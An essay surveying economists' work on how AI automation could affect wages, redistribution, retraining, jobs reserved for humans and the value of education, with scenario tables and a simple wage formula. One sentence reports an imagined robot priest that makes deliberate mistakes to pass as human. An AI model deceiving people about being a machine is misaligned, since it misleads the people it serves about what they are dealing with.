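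Korinek and Stiglitz favor this kind of tax because it doesn't reduce the amount of land. Similarly, taxing a windfall on existing equipment wouldn't reduce the amount of that equipment. In the single-machine example, the government could take the $33 from the owners of other capital and return it to the workers. Both groups would be as well off as before, and the machine's owner would still have the extra $100. In practice, tax officials would struggle to separate old equipment from new, and a tax on new equipment would discourage investment. If direct transfers were impossible, shorter patents could help by letting competitors lower their prices sooner, though they might also slow innovation.

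Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a more speculative future in which AI systems own property and act for themselves. Landowners could still live on their land and use it however high its price rose, but they might be tempted to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that society might have to stop them from selling it to AIs.

To show how well people might live without wages, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6 percent of the country's workforce and can receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the Social Security retirement age to 18 and pay each adult an average of more than $150,000 a year. They also point out that as machines made families richer, parents stopped relying on their children's wages and sent them to school instead.

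But Qatar also has migrant workers, who make up the other 94 percent of its workforce and can't claim most of these benefits. After full automation, people in countries that own little land or capital might be in a similar position, but without jobs. Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance mostly to citizens of rich democracies, where social spending has grown for a century. Workers had votes during that century, but employers also needed their labor. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that increasingly wealthy innovators could use their political influence to block redistribution. Barnett himself doesn't rule out that people will lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and they could then no longer fall back on wages.

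## What education could still do if some work stays human

People could still rely on wages if machines never learned to do some kinds of work, or if customers and voters insisted that people do it. Education could help in both cases, but it would have to teach different things. In the first case, students would need skills that machines lack. In the second, a machine may be just as skilled, but customers pay because the worker is human.

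### Retraining when AI takes over office work

Korinek and colleagues model partial automation by dividing American workers into two groups. About 62 percent work in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and AI can do a growing share of their tasks. Everyone else, including electricians and construction workers, has a job that AI doesn't affect directly. The model stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

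When AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer people to do them. They lower pay only gradually, so they also lay people off. Displaced workers can look for jobs in the other group, but in normal times they are only 17 percent as likely to get one as someone already in that group. Korinek and colleagues estimated this figure from survey data, and in their extreme scenario they assume it falls to 4 percent.

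None of the three scenarios has a probability attached. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and no new tasks appear for people.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
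| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Cognitive workers' unemployment (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Total labor income barely changes in the extreme scenario because workers get a much smaller share of a much larger economy. If GDP without AI were 100, workers would receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. With AI, GDP is 132. Workers receive 45 percent of it, still about 60, and the owners of capital receive about 72.

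This near-perfect balance is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, especially the one for how readily investors supply more capital when returns rise. The paper's figures imply that total labor income would be about 17 percent lower than without AI if investors responded much less to higher returns, and about 17 percent higher if they supplied unlimited capital at the usual return.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, an individual who moves out of cognitive work earns about 51 percent more in 2030 than one who stays. But they assume that movers earn the full wage of their new group immediately, and they leave out the cost of retraining. They acknowledge both simplifications and cite research showing that displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and that these losses are concentrated among those who change occupation.

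Suppose an office job and another job would each have paid $60,000 without AI, but in the extreme scenario the office job pays about $53,000 and the other about $80,000. An office worker who gives up two years' pay to retrain loses about $106,000. She needs almost four years in the new job to make that up, even if tuition is free. Retraining costs less for someone who is already unemployed. The pay advantage doesn't last, because in the model's long run people keep moving to the better-paid job until both groups earn the same wage.

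Few people move to other occupations in time. By 2030, cognitive jobs for about 13 of every 100 people in the labor force have disappeared, and other occupations have added jobs for only about five. The rest are unemployed.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, gives the example of programmers and call-center agents becoming electricians and nurses. But the paper counts all healthcare practitioners, including nurses, as cognitive workers, so a programmer who retrained as a nurse would still be in the group whose pay falls. In reality, nurses might do well because AI can't bathe a patient, but the model can't show this because everyone in a group earns the same wage.

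In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that Korinek and colleagues make the adjustment look too hard. An accountant who is about to retire doesn't have to become a nurse, because a young person can study nursing instead of accounting. Tabarrok concedes that such choices won't make much difference by 2030, but expects them to matter over ten years. If so, education could do more through people's first choice of career than through retraining, provided students can tell which jobs will still be safe when they graduate.

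Julian Jacobs, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that US government retraining programs historically haven't helped much. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment nevertheless recommends trying out applied training, along with wage insurance, which typically covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job.

### Whether new jobs would need people

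Displaced workers might also train for jobs that don't exist yet. The economist David Autor told the podcast 3 Takeaways that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2020 worked in specialties that were absent in 1940. Nobody could have studied for most of those jobs in 1940, so the figure supports a broad education that makes later learning easier more than it supports training in a particular trade.

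In *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* exchange with Martha Gimbel and Korinek, Autor stressed that technology complements people's work as well as automating it. Korinek's main argument against relying on new jobs, made in his paper with Suh, is that a new job only combines old tasks in a new way. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems. It involves deciding what result one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. Machines that could do all of the old tasks could therefore do the new job too.

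This argument is convincing for full automation, where machines can also plan and combine tasks. It has little bearing on an economy in which machines still lack a few of the necessary abilities. Even there, recent history is some reason for caution. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of them over the next 30 years.

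Partial automation could also make human judgment more valuable. MIT's *Beyond job displacement* summarizes an article in which Autor and Neil Thompson argue that wages depend on which tasks machines take over, so people might earn more if AI handled only the routine parts of their jobs.

But people often acquire judgment by doing routine work. In lecture slides titled *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) asks whether they can acquire it without the drudgery that AI increasingly does. A junior lawyer, for example, may learn to spot a dangerous contract by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. If AI reads the ordinary ones, law schools or firms may have to create practice cases that no client needs and pay beginners to work on them. Education would then take over some of the training that employers now provide through ordinary work.

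### Jobs that people keep for people

Korinek lists eight reasons why people might still have work after AGI, four of which he considers temporary. Companies need time to build and adopt machines. Machines must learn things that nobody has written down, such as how to restore an antique clock. Many customers will trust human professionals more, at least at first. And laws require people in some roles, such as judge, lawmaker and company officer.

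Training might do little to help people do these jobs well. Korinek expects that doctors and lawyers will increasingly act as a "human veneer", passing on AI advice because their own judgment would often make it worse. A medical degree could still pay well if the law required one, though more because of the license than the knowledge. Lawmakers could drop that requirement at any time, and patients who wanted cheaper care would have a reason to ask them to.

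The four more lasting reasons depend on customers and citizens caring that a human does the work. Parents may want their children to bond with a human carer. Sports fans and ballet audiences may want to watch a person push against human limits. Believers may not accept a religious rite performed by a machine. And people may have to judge whether AI systems still act in line with human values. Schools could teach childcare, counseling, performance or theology, but it's less clear what they would teach the people who check AI systems, because Korinek bases that role on human preferences and experience rather than intelligence.

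Some of these preferences would create far more jobs than others. If one adult looks after four children, a million children need 250,000 carers, while a million soccer fans can all watch the same 22 players. A program that trained displaced workers for personal care could therefore place many more of them in jobs than one that trained athletes or musicians, even if people spent as much on sports or music as on care.

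Korinek doesn't expect even the lasting reasons for keeping work human to protect jobs forever. Someone who insists on a human therapist may have to pass up a machine that gets better every year. Korinek and Suh add that it might become hard to justify using human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer. They also imagine a robot priest that makes deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

### What happens when everyone trains for the same jobs

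Reserved work has one great advantage over other work after AGI. Restrepo's ceiling on pay for supplementary work exists because firms would automate the work if it paid any more. Firms can't do that if customers refuse to accept a machine. Pay for reserved work could therefore keep growing with the economy, but it also depends on how many people want to do it:

wage = s × Y / N

Here Y is total income, s is the share of it spent on the labor of reserved workers, and N is the number of those workers. Suppose total income is $100 billion a year and s is 5 percent. If 100,000 people do reserved work, they earn $50,000 each. If displaced workers retrain and the number rises to a million, each earns $5,000, because even though the new workers are qualified, the same $5 billion is divided among more people. If the economy then grew tenfold and s stayed the same, each of the million workers would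 earn $50,000.

The share may change as human services become cheaper. How much pay falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more customers buy when the price drops. The example above assumes an elasticity of 1. If it is 2, so that a 1 percent price cut attracts about 2 percent more business, ten times as many workers would lower the wage from $50,000 to about $16,000. If it is 0.5, because most families need only one childcare place, the wage would fall to $500.

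Better training could still help an individual. A counselor who is unusually good with grieving families may win clients from others and charge more. But if total spending on counseling stays the same, her extra income comes out of other counselors' earnings. A profession could also keep pay high by limiting training places, which would protect the people who got in but leave everyone else to compete for the remaining jobs. So education can affect who gets the well-paid work reserved for humans, but wages for most people would hold up only if customers kept spending enough of their money on one another's labor as they got richer.

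### Slowing or redirecting automation

Governments could also reserve some work for people by law. Korinek and Suh calculate how quickly a government should allow automation if it wants wages to grow as fast as possible. Very slow automation holds back the growth that raises wages. The best pace is 1 − σ times the pace at which wages stop growing, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In their simulations, wages stop growing when the pace of automation reaches 18 percent a year, so if σ is 0.5, the best pace is 9 percent a year. That is still much faster than the pace of automation in their business-as-usual scenario.

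They apply such a limit to the scenario in which machines could do everything after 20 years. For the first 14 years, the government doesn't have to restrain automation. Then it starts to reserve some tasks for people, and wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy still grows, but society gives up some of the output that full automation would have produced. The loss is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100 percent.

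Giving people money would be far cheaper than restricting the economy to preserve their work. Suppose the restricted economy produces 1 percent of what the unrestricted one could. A 1 percent tax on the unrestricted economy's output would then raise as much as the restricted economy's entire output, and people wouldn't have to work for it. Permanent limits make sense mainly if people value the work itself or don't trust future governments to keep paying them. A temporary delay is easier to defend, because the early cost is low and students could finish their training and use it for a while.

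In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz consider the less drastic approach of changing the technology instead of the worker. For example, a hospital might be able to choose between software that reads medical scans alone and software that helps nurses read them. If both work about equally well, subsidizing the software that helps nurses costs little and gives them a reason to learn to read scans. If the software that works alone becomes much better, keeping the nurses' jobs means worse care for patients. Steering therefore suits partial automation better than full automation, when human help would no longer improve the machine's work.

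Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) warns that retraining, job matching and help with moving may not restore full employment if AI can replace people across most of the economy. It treats steering or staggering the introduction of AI as a possible next step if those measures fail, and says economic theory supports this if the disruption is large and governments lack good ways to redistribute income.

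### Schooling for other reasons

Korinek expects AGI to undermine the economic returns to higher education because, by definition, it can do the critical thinking and complex problem-solving that universities teach. He sees an early sign in studies showing that generative AI helps less skilled and less experienced workers most. These studies support his point about the skill premium, since experts lose part of their lead, but they don't show that experts' wages will fall, because AI can make experts more productive too.

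He predicts that demand for university places will drop because degrees will be a weaker signal of a person's value to employers and AI tutors will offer cheaper teaching. A prestigious degree might still bring social status. Demand for basic schooling should fall less, since children also go to school to learn to live with others.

Korinek was blunter in a September 2025 interview with the Richmond Fed's magazine *Econ Focus*. He said that if AI advances very quickly, schools may be training the equivalent of spinners and weavers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and today's human capital may become "a legacy asset". But he wants students at every level to become fluent in AI, and he planned to help teach a course on it at his children's primary school.

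His advice makes sense as a hedge against uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, because until then people who use AI well can get much more done. But Korinek warns in his 2024 essay that these skills will need constant updating, and an AI system that can do a whole job alone doesn't need a skilled user. He also told the magazine that he expected robotics to advance very quickly within a few years, so training for manual work may not be much safer.

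Korinek said he and his wife care more about raising their children to be happy people and good citizens than good workers. His essay argues that education will keep its civic value after it loses most of its economic value, because citizens will have to understand how AI is affecting society and take part in decisions about it. Taking part in those decisions could also matter for their incomes if most people came to depend on government transfers instead of wages.
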